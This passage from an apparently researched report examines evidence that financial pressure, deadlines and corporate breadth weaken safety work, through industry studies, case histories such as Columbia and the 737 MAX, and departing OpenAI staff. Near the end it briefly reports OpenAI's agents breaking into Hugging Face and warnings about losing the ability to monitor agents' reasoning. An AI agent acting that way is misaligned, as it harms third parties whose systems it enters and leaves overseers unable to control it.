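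Listed firms also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside, so a fall in the novelty of their in-house work doesn't mean they stopped innovating. Bernstein assumes that a market fall affects a firm's later research only through its decision to list. His results are relevant to any AI developer that sells shares to the public, but they concern ownership rather than the number of products a company has.

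*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that the number of papers published by scientists at large companies fell between 1980 and 2006 in a range of industries. Investors also came to value companies' scientific research less, while the value they placed on patents held steady. An earlier version of the paper linked the decline to globalisation and to companies narrowing their range of businesses. If narrowing did contribute, breadth may once have protected basic research, because nobody can predict where a discovery will be useful and a company with many businesses has more chances to use it. However, the link between narrowing and the decline is an association within a broad trend, and much else changed for large companies over those 26 years.

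### Money and accidents

Studies of financial pressure and safety can measure their outcome more directly, because accidents are recorded. Rose (1990) examined 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the correlation doesn't prove that a shortage of money made flying more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, also point out that such studies cover few firms in particular industries.

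Their own study covered 2,251 US companies between 2002 and 2009. They matched the companies' accounts with injury records from 25,380 workplaces, which gave them 43,721 annual records. To avoid comparing different kinds of workplaces, they compared each workplace with itself in other years and allowed for trends in its industry and state. Only the 7,918 workplaces that appeared more than once could contribute to this comparison.

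Injuries increased after the parent company took on more debt. A one-standard-deviation rise in debt, equal to about 22% of the company's assets, was associated with 5.6% more injuries the next year. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every 100 workers, so this is roughly one extra injury for every 430 workers. The effect is modest, but it is larger than existing estimates of the effect of a government inspection that ends in a penalty. Injuries that kept people off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

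Injuries were linked to a company's debt in the two preceding years, but not to its debt in later years. This makes it less likely that the cost of injuries was driving companies into debt. Still, Cohn and Wardlaw don't treat the result as strong evidence of cause. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries overall, for example, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time.

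They therefore looked for events that changed a company's finances for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Workplaces whose parent companies had such profits became safer than similar workplaces elsewhere.
- When credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008, companies with large debts falling due lost access to cash. Their injury rates rose relative to those of other companies.
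- Oil prices went from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008. Workplaces that produced no oil, but belonged to oil companies, became safer as the price rose.

Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by between 8.4% and 11.9%, depending on the event. The estimate from the financial crisis is the least reliable, because injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently before the crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw rematched the groups on one characteristic at a time, the estimates kept the same direction and all but one remained statistically significant.

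The oil result is relevant to breadth because safety in one business seemed to depend on profits from another. When crude oil became expensive, oil companies' chemical plants had fewer injuries, even though the higher price didn't raise the plants' own earnings. Headquarters probably shared the oil profits with them, as the slack and winner-picking arguments predict. The same link would put the plants at risk when oil prices fell. This test covered only 150 workplaces at 19 companies, and it doesn't show how safe the plants would have been under separate ownership.

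Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is an easy target for cuts because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to evaluate. Companies rarely track how much they spend on it. Yet injuries are expensive for the employer. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each one reduces a company's value by about $99,000, though they advise readers to treat this figure with caution. If companies short of money fail to prevent injuries that they will pay for, they have even less reason to prevent harm to people outside the company.

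Lenders can add to the pressure, because many loans set conditions on a company's finances and give lenders influence over a borrower that breaks them. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the cost-cutting that creditors then demand to worse safety for ordinary employees. A developer that had borrowed heavily to build data centres could face similar demands even if it had added no new products.

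### Earnings targets and high prices

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings, and the share price may fall if the company misses them. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used workplace records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration to compare companies that met or narrowly beat the forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers who are just short of a target can still reach it by making people work harder or by cutting costs, so meeting or narrowly beating a forecast is a sign that they may have done so.

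OHS Insider's *New Study Says Managers May Compromise Safety Due to Earnings Expectations* reports that injury rates were roughly 12% higher at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts. These companies had increased workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Both changes could cause injuries even if nobody meant to put workers at risk. In a summary of their study, Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers and workers may not realise how a push for output leads to injuries.

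The study's main weakness is that it infers pressure from results. Some companies that missed their forecasts must have tried just as hard and failed, which would make the true effect of pressure larger than 12%. Companies that often narrowly beat forecasts may also be managed differently from others, which could make the true effect smaller.

Pressure to produce and lack of money often occur together, but studying mines can help separate their effects. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that a single mine can hardly influence. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also makes every hour of stopped production more expensive. They found that price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules, while extra cash that didn't make production more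 valuable reduced injuries.

This agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw on the effect of extra money but also shows the limits of that effect. In a boom, a company can afford more safety work but has a stronger reason to skip it, and in mining the second effect was larger. An AI developer with fast-growing sales similarly has more money for tests, but each week of testing before a launch costs it more in lost revenue.

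### Nuclear reactors after deregulation

Commercial pressure doesn't always make an industry more dangerous. Starting in the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

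Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared nuclear reactors before and after utilities sold them, with unsold reactors as a control group. She found that safety improved at the sold reactors. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, even though the reactors produced more electricity, which could have exposed them to more accidents. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare.

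Her explanation is that a reactor costs a lot to build and little to run, so its owner loses large profits whenever it is shut down, and an unsafe event can lead to a long shutdown. Owners who depended on market income therefore had a strong reason to improve maintenance, while a regulated utility could recover many of its costs from customers.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns, correcting what Lei and Tsai considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The dispute leaves the improvement in doubt, but a smaller improvement is not evidence that safety got worse. None of these measures captures the risk of a meltdown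 directly, because meltdowns are too rare to analyze statistically.

The sales changed both a reactor's owner and its source of income, so they are a poor test of breadth. Research on utilities that split up is a better one. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal-fired power stations out of a single large utility and into separate generating companies. Forced outages fell by 25%. The states still owned the new companies, so private ownership does not explain the gain, but giving managers a narrower task may have contributed to it. However, outages measure reliability, and a plant can run reliably while its workers or neighbours are in danger.

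### Comparing the results

In the table, "strong" means that something outside the companies' control did much to determine which of them the cause affected. The label does not reflect how closely the companies resemble AI developers.

| Study | Cause studied | Outcome | Direction | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seru | Purchase by a conglomerate | Novelty of the acquired firm's patents | About 60% lower | Strong, but covers only acquired firms |
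| Koh and colleagues | Purchase that makes the buyer more diverse | Buyer's patents | Nearly 18 more a year | Fairly strong; working paper |
| Berger and Ofek; Campa and Kedia | Breadth | Market value | Lower at first; loss shrinks or reverses after adjustment | Weak at first, then moderate |
| Bernstein | Stock market listing | Novelty of in-house patents | About 40% lower | Strong |
| Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi | Narrower range of businesses, among other causes | Papers by company scientists | Fewer | Weak |
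| Rose | Low profits | Airline accidents | More | Weak to moderate |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt | Workplace injuries | 5.6% more | Moderate |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Extra cash flow | Workplace injuries | 8.4% to 11.9% fewer | Fairly strong, except for the financial crisis |
| Caskey and Ozel | Earnings targets | Workplace injuries | Roughly 12% more | Moderate |
| Charles and colleagues | High metal prices | Mining injuries | More, though extra cash alone means fewer | Strong |
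| Hausman; Lei and Tsai | Sale of reactors to market-based owners | Unsafe events | Fewer, or no clear change | Moderate; disputed |

The two figures for Cohn and Wardlaw refer to a rise of one standard deviation in debt or cash flow.

### What carries over to AI developers

The link between financial pressure and safety is the most likely to apply to AI. Studies have found it in several industries using different research designs, and AI safety research is at least as slow to pay off and as hard to value as safety spending in a factory. A developer's ability to raise money matters more than whether it makes a profit. OpenAI can lose billions in a quarter without having to cut safety work, as long as investors keep funding it. If they stopped, its loss-making ventures and its safety teams would compete for the remaining money.

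The findings on earnings targets and metal prices should also apply to AI labs, because a launch date creates a similar temptation to overwork people and shorten checks. These effects come from pressure to ship, though, rather than from spreading across many ventures.

Seru's findings apply best when a developer with many businesses buys a small research company. They apply less well when a developer starts a new product itself, since nobody has to join a new organisation. The harm may also be smaller than Seru's findings suggest when the new product uses the same models as the old ones. Koh and colleagues found that closely related technology made research more productive, and most of Anthropic's products are ways of using Claude, so they have more to offer an alignment team than a social video app does.

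The reactor result depends much more on its setting. Hausman stresses that her explanation requires a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without that threat, an owner could leave a fault unrepaired and keep earning money. The US nuclear industry also has its own monitoring body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Wolak and Taylor credit with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examines safety incentives under the federal Price-Anderson Act, which required commercial nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million in financial protection.

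Frontier AI developers in the United States have no equivalent of this whole arrangement. Their incentives also differ before a product goes on sale. A reactor owner who prevents a fault keeps the reactor running and earning, whereas a developer that spends another month testing a model usually earns nothing from it in that time. The incentives become more alike after release, when a serious failure could force the developer to withdraw the model. Even then, commercial incentives would mostly favour preventing failures that customers notice.

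AI also lacks the accident statistics that made most of these studies possible. US employers must log every injury that meets a common definition, and Cohn and Wardlaw could divide the number of injuries by the hours people worked. AI developers keep no shared log of minor failures with a common measure of use. Even a good log might not show the risk of the most serious harm. Hausman had to assume that small faults at a reactor rise and fall with the risk of a disaster, and nobody has shown that a model's everyday errors are related in the same way to the harm it could do.

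## Historical cases of mission drift

Official inquiries can partly make up for AI's lack of accident statistics. Investigators with access to budgets, emails and witnesses can trace how a spending cut or a deadline affected a particular decision. However, they usually study one organisation at a time, and only after something has gone wrong.

### NASA before the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

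NASA had been overstretched for years. In 1990 a committee under the aerospace executive Norman Augustine warned that the agency was "trying to do too much" for its budget, and recommended raising the budget by about 10% a year. Instead, the budget lost 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002. NASA's leaders chose to look for savings rather than cancel any major programme. The agency continued to develop a space station, send probes to other planets and fly the shuttle, and in 1994 it also took on developing a new launch vehicle.

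The shuttle programme bore much of the cost, losing about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. In 1994 the White House budget office told NASA to cover any overspending on the station from its budget for human space flight, in which the shuttle was the only other large programme. NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station in 1997 alone. In 2001 Congress took another $40 million from the shuttle, at NASA's request, to pay for a Mars project. The shuttle's workforce, including contractors, shrank by 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Annual spending on upgrades fell from $454.5 million in 1994 to $175.2 million in 1999. NASA then proposed a programme of safety upgrades, but deferred or rejected nearly all of them.

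It is harder to show that these cuts made the shuttle more dangerous. Reviewers in 1994 thought NASA had made the early cuts mainly by becoming more efficient, and one analysis called them a "healthy tightening up". The board found "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safety, though it judged that by 2003 the programme was operating too close to too many of its limits.

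The shuttle also had a deadline because of the station. By 2001 the station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House made any expansion beyond a basic version depend on NASA staying within budget and on schedule. NASA planned to launch the last American part of the basic version, a connecting module called Node 2, on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when managers chose it, but delays used up the spare time. By late summer 2002 NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. In December 2002 programme managers expected to be one or two months late, but they kept the target.

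The station's deadline affected Columbia's last flight, even though that flight had nothing to do with the station. Before NASA began building the station, it could delay one mission and fly another in its place. Once construction began, the station's parts had to go up in a fixed order, so a delay to one flight affected those behind it. NASA also needed Columbia back promptly to modify it for a later station flight. Adding ventures and facing a deadline were separate causes in the Larch illustrations, but at NASA one venture created a deadline for another because they shared vehicles and staff.

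In October 2002 foam came off the same part of another shuttle's tank and hit a booster rocket. NASA had formally classed earlier known losses from that spot as anomalies, but this time managers classed it as a less serious "action" and didn't require an answer until after the next launch. During Columbia's flight, NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the damaged wing, but managers declined to obtain them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, mostly asked what the strike meant for the next flight. The board concluded that the February deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both strikes. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but the board considered the workforce's account better supported.

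Part of the explanation predates the budget cuts and the deadline. Debris had struck the shuttle on every flight, and the first known loss of foam from that part of the tank was in 1983. Each safe return made the next strike seem less alarming, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance". Money and deadlines help explain why NASA kept flying before it had solved the problem, but they explain less fully why engineers and managers had come to regard foam loss as routine maintenance.

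Safety staff were in a poor position to challenge this view. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw, so a programme could decide how much safety work to buy. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to assess his own work. NASA later cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that Hal Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, named the loss of "checks and balances" as the organisational cause of that accident.

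NASA had a separate safety staff, but it depended on the shuttle programme for money and information. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, which is to put hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, would therefore not have been enough. A safety team at an AI developer could have the same problem if it must ask a product group for compute, however many products the company sells.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

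Boeing already made airliners, military aircraft and spacecraft when it merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Critics often date Boeing's decline from the merger, saying that managers then cared more about cost and the share price and less about engineering. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The fullest political inquiry into the crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. They discuss the merger and its effect on Boeing's culture as background. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the committee identified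 five main factors in the aircraft's failure, including production pressures, faulty assumptions about the design and a culture of concealment.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under competitive pressure from Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing responded in 2011 by putting new engines on the 737, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. Designing a new aircraft would have taken years longer. The larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both 737 MAX crashes, false readings caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly.

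Boeing also had a commercial reason to draw little attention to MCAS. It had told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed the training. Pilots' manuals left out the software's role, and many pilots learned about it only after the first crash.

Boeing's engineers had some authority to object, but their working conditions made it difficult to use. The FAA delegates some of its checks to Boeing employees, who act for the regulator but are paid by Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 737 MAX programme also had a countdown clock. In 2018 a senior manager at the factory urged Boeing to halt production because of exhausted workers and quality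 problems, but Boeing kept the line running. Boeing had already settled the design of MCAS by then, so pressure on the design team could explain the flaw in the software, but pressure in the factory can't.

None of these steps required Boeing to run many businesses. The 737 was its best-selling aircraft, not a neglected division. Boeing also wasn't short of money, since it spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. The buybacks are evidence about its owners' priorities, not evidence that other ventures took money from the 737. The merger may have changed what managers valued, but it happened 14 years before Boeing launched the MAX, and much else changed in that time.

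Boeing and the FAA both replied that the certification had complied with FAA rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure answered that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months proved the rules inadequate. These positions could both be correct, because a plane can comply with weak rules and still be unsafe. When the committee published its findings, Boeing also said that it had learned from its mistakes and strengthened its safety practices. In late 2019, it had given one executive responsibility for product and services safety.

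The crashes led to the grounding of the MAX and billions of dollars in losses for Boeing (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Boeing's commercial self-interest should have led it to fit a second sensor. Boeing had plenty of money, unlike the cash-strapped companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, but it was under pressure from a competitor.

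### Bell Labs

The Bell Labs case concerns research rather than accidents. Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network as a regulated monopoly until 1984. Researchers there invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published the founding paper of information theory a year later.

Bell Labs had two main sources of money. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, paid to develop equipment it planned to make. AT&T paid for basic research largely out of fees from its local telephone companies, which could usually recover the cost through customers' bills. Jon Gertner's history *The Idea Factory* (2012) describes how this steady income let managers support work for many years before it was useful. Researchers did not need a product launch to justify their salaries, and no competitor could take away the customers whose bills funded the research.

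AT&T also had an unusually narrow business. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay in regulated communications, which kept it from selling computers commercially. It also had to license its existing patents to other companies. Bell Labs did much of its broad scientific work while AT&T was legally confined to one industry.

The 1984 break-up took away AT&T's local telephone companies and the fees they paid it, exposed it to more competition for long-distance calls, and freed it to enter the computer business. Some Bell Labs staff moved to a new research company owned by the local operators. AT&T therefore became broader in the same period as its research lost protected funding, so the effects of the two changes are difficult to separate.

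Bell Labs kept producing important science after AT&T's break-up. Steven Chu and his colleagues there used lasers to cool atoms in 1985, work for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. In 1994 Peter Shor devised a method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. Research can continue after its original funding arrangements end because experienced scientists, equipment and half-finished projects remain. A survey of Bell Labs' discoveries ten years after the break-up could easily have missed the decline. Anyone who judged an AI lab's long-term research by this year's papers would face the same delay.

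In 1996 AT&T separated its equipment business as Lucent Technologies, which took most of Bell Labs. Lucent's business was narrower than AT&T's, but it depended on selling equipment and meeting investors' expectations, a pressure that the studies of stock market listings also found. US regulators later accused Lucent of improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue in 2000. When telephone companies reduced spending soon afterwards, Lucent cut tens of thousands of jobs. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and by 2008 the journal *Nature* could find only four scientists still working in Bell Labs' basic physics department.

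Breadth explains this history poorly. Research flourished under a company with one protected business, weakened as AT&T became broader, and then shrank much further under the narrower Lucent. The loss of secure income fits all three periods better, but it can't explain everything, because Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found a wider decline in company science.

### Microfinance

Mission drift has a more exact meaning in microfinance, which provides small loans to people whom ordinary banks seldom serve. A lender drifts if it sets out to serve the poor and gradually moves to better-off customers, who borrow more and cost less to serve per dollar lent.

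The standard example of mission drift is Compartamos, which began in Mexico in 1990 as a charitable lending programme, mainly for poor women. It became a company in 2000 and a bank in 2006. In April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of its shares for roughly $450 million, none of which went into the bank. Borrowers were paying around 100% a year in interest and tax. Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, accused Compartamos of behaving like the moneylenders that microfinance was meant to replace. Its defenders replied that high profits had paid for growth from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 in 2006. Charities were also among the sellers and could use their gains for further work.

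The dispute over Compartamos was about how much profit a lender to the poor should make. Whichever side was right, breadth had little to do with it. Compartamos still made most of its money from small loans to women, and it had been charging high interest rates for years before the share sale.

In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm tested whether the microfinance industry as a whole was drifting from its mission. They used rating agencies' reports to track 379 lenders in 74 countries over time, with data spanning 11 years in all. Their main measure was average loan size, because poorer people tend to borrow less. They also recorded whether lenders were moving from group to individual loans, from the countryside to towns, or away from women.

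They found no increase in average loan size across the industry, and no general shift towards individual loans or urban customers. Lenders with higher average profits did tend to make larger loans, but so did those with higher average costs. If arranging any loan costs $20, that is 20% of a $100 loan but only 2% of a $1,000 loan. A lender that can't reduce the $20 has a strong reason to look for bigger borrowers, even if nobody is pressing it for profit.

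Average loan size is an imperfect measure. It rises if a poor customer's business grows and she borrows more, even though the lender still serves her. It also leaves out interest rates, so a lender could charge very high rates and show no drift. The sample covers only lenders that had obtained a rating, which may have been better run or more commercial than the rest. An average can also stay flat while some lenders drift and others move the opposite way. Still, the study is much better evidence about the industry than one famous share sale.

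### How the four cases compare

| Case | Did breadth rise? | Did deadlines tighten? | Did safety or research staff lose authority? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1990 to 2003 | A little, while the budget lost value | Yes, because of the space station | They had little independence to begin with, then lost staff and inspections | Loss of Columbia and seven astronauts |
| Boeing, 1997 to 2019 | Yes, with the merger in 1997 | Yes, after Airbus's launch in 2010 | Some engineers acting for the FAA reported pressure | Two crashes and 346 deaths |
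| Bell Labs, 1984 to 2008 | Yes after 1984, then narrower under Lucent | Pressure for commercial results grew | Researchers lost their protected income | Basic research shrank over more than 20 years |
| Compartamos, 1990 to 2007 | Hardly | No known deadline, but profit became more important | No clear equivalent | Rapid growth and high profits; no general drift in the industry's loan sizes |

NASA is the only case with a documented transfer of money from one large programme to another, followed by a safety failure in the programme that lost the money. Even in this case, the shuttle's share of the budget mattered more than the number of programmes NASA ran. NASA could have run the same projects without taking money from the shuttle if Congress had paid for the space station's overspending.

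### Why case histories mislead

These organisations are a poor sample because people remember them for something that went badly wrong or, in the case of Bell Labs, for having once been exceptionally good.

Suppose an industry has 100 companies, and 40 of them add new businesses. Four of those 40 have a serious accident, as do six of the other 60. The accident rate is 10% in both groups, so adding businesses made no difference. But someone who writes the history of all ten accidents will find recent expansion in four of them. For each of the four, an investigator could probably find a distracted manager, a team that lost staff and a memo that warned of trouble. The 36 companies that expanded without an accident may have had all of these too, but nobody investigates them.

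An investigator who looks only at Columbia's final flight can't tell how often shuttles flew safely under the same pressures. Between the return to service after Challenger and the Columbia accident, NASA flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle, many of them with reduced budgets and smaller staffs. One shuttle was lost in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88, so on this record alone, the shuttle was safer in the later period. But two accidents are far too few to show that the cuts did no harm, and improvements made after Challenger may have hidden the cuts' effects.

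Hindsight also changes which warnings seem important. In 1989 the US Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a shuttle with 98% reliability would have an even chance of a loss within 34 flights. After 2003, NASA's critics could quote that estimate as an ignored warning. But the estimate predates most of the budget cuts, which suggests that another loss was likely even with the earlier, larger workforce.

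The Bell Labs example has the opposite bias. Bell Labs became famous for the transistor, and it would probably have looked less impressive a few decades later even with the same funding, because few laboratories make two discoveries of that importance. A fairer history would include industrial laboratories that lost their protected income and remained productive, and others that kept it and produced little. Mersland and Strøm's study avoids much of this problem by including hundreds of lenders that never became notorious.

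These biases affect estimates of how often breadth causes harm much more than they affect evidence of how harm happened in a particular case. For example, NASA's budget records would show that money moved from the shuttle to the station even if the shuttle had not later crashed.

### The US Navy as a counter-case

The US Navy runs aircraft, surface ships, submarines, bases and hospitals, yet it has an impressive safety record with nuclear reactors. By 2003 its nuclear ships had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. There could still have been some risk, since a true rate of one accident in every 1,800 reactor-years would leave about a 5% chance of such a clean record.

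The board studied the Navy for lessons about managing risk, not as a test of breadth. It attributed much of the Navy's success to how it divided authority. In SUBSAFE, the submarine safety programme, a manager responsible for cost and schedule can relax a safety requirement only if the organisation that sets technical requirements and the one that checks compliance both agree. SUBSAFE is also relatively protected from budget pressure. In the separate reactor programme, the director serves at least eight years, and leaders ask for dissenting opinions. If nobody disagrees, they expect managers to examine the decision more critically themselves.

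The Navy also put more effort than NASA into learning from other people's mistakes. Since 1996 its reactor programme had taught the lessons of the Challenger accident to more than 5,000 of its personnel. NASA had made little use of its past accidents when training new engineers and future managers.

The Navy learned some of these practices from failure. It created SUBSAFE two months after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963, and it lost another, Scorpion, in 1968. The board also picked the Navy for its good record, which introduces the reverse of the usual bias, because other broad organisations may have had similar rules and still had accidents. The board's other example, the Aerospace Corporation, independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but the rockets and their cargoes also differed.

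Even with these limits, the Navy is a clear counterexample to the claim that a broad organisation can't sustain good safety work. A broad technology company such as Google could in principle give a safety team its own budget and the power to stop a release, while a company with a single product could deny its team both. But the Navy had no commercial rival to beat to market, so its record is better evidence about breadth than about competition.

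## What current and former staff have said

Inquiries like the one into Columbia usually begin after a disaster, but employees can speak sooner, and they know things their company doesn't publish. The weight a statement deserves depends on what the speaker could have known. The head of a safety team knows whether it got the processors it asked for. He knows less about why another team got them and can only guess whether his team would have fared better at a company with fewer products.

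### Products and compute at OpenAI

Jan Leike made the best-known complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. He also said his team was "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, although OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the company's compute.

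Leike ran the team, so his statement is good evidence that it lacked compute while OpenAI was busy with products, but it is weak evidence that the number of products was the reason. He explained the shortage with a remark about shiny products, which could mean either that OpenAI had too many products or that it was releasing the main ones too hastily. The second reading seems more likely, because OpenAI had not yet launched the Sora app, the Atlas browser or advertising in ChatGPT when he left. It was a narrower company then than when its managers complained about side quests two years later.

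Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that departures that year had reduced the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo said nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". He thought OpenAI was pushing people who focused on AGI safety to the margins.

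Kokotajlo had left four months before the interview, so he probably relied on former colleagues for the later figure. He also left out staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. Goldman notes that some Superalignment researchers had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. Losing 14 of 30 specialists is a serious setback for long-term safety research, but OpenAI's total safety staff could still have grown over the same months.

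The departures also had different causes. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left by May 2024, and OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them for allegedly leaking information. Kokotajlo left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as AGI approached. In a letter supporting a California AI safety bill, he and William Saunders, another former employee, said they had resigned because they "lost trust" in how OpenAI would develop its systems, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Distrust of a company's leaders is a separate complaint from having too many products, and cutting products would not necessarily restore trust.

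OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed rigorous debate about risks. In the statement Goldman quoted, OpenAI did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers.

### Freedom to publish and to speak

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as senior adviser on its readiness for AGI. Fortune (2024) wrote that his departure and a former colleague's accusation of copyright infringement raised serious questions about OpenAI's culture and direction. Brundage gave a milder account in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, saying that he wanted more time for research on the whole industry, more independence and more freedom to publish.

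Brundage found it hard to write about everything he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people scrutinised what it published. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped to write OpenAI's rules, but the limits had become too much for him. Kokotajlo, who was more critical, described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was fit to publish. Both accounts suggest that a developer can hold back long-term research without cutting the research budget. A company with one famous product could be just as cautious about publishing as a company with many products.

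Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he doubted OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He praised the company's growing investment in safety culture and still recommended working there. He also warned that developers cut corners because they expect rivals to do the same and can't check whether those rivals actually do. This is an argument about competition, and he said he was not singling out OpenAI.

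The dispute over speech became much more bitter in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent non-profit that tests AI models. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its "near-term interests".

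OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, but did not explain how. Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, found the reasons OpenAI first gave weak and noted that they differed between the three, although OpenAI held the three meetings at the same time. He also cited Wall Street Journal reporting that traced the dismissals to a leak investigation.

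Without the details of the alleged breach, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to outside evaluators, as Wang warned. None of the three blamed OpenAI's range of businesses.

### Advertising and the pressures at Anthropic

Zoë Hitzig came closest to blaming a particular venture. She resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, after two years working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes the New York Times guest essay in which she explained why she left. She argued that people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they think it has no hidden motive, and that advertising gives OpenAI a reason to use those confidences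 to influence them.

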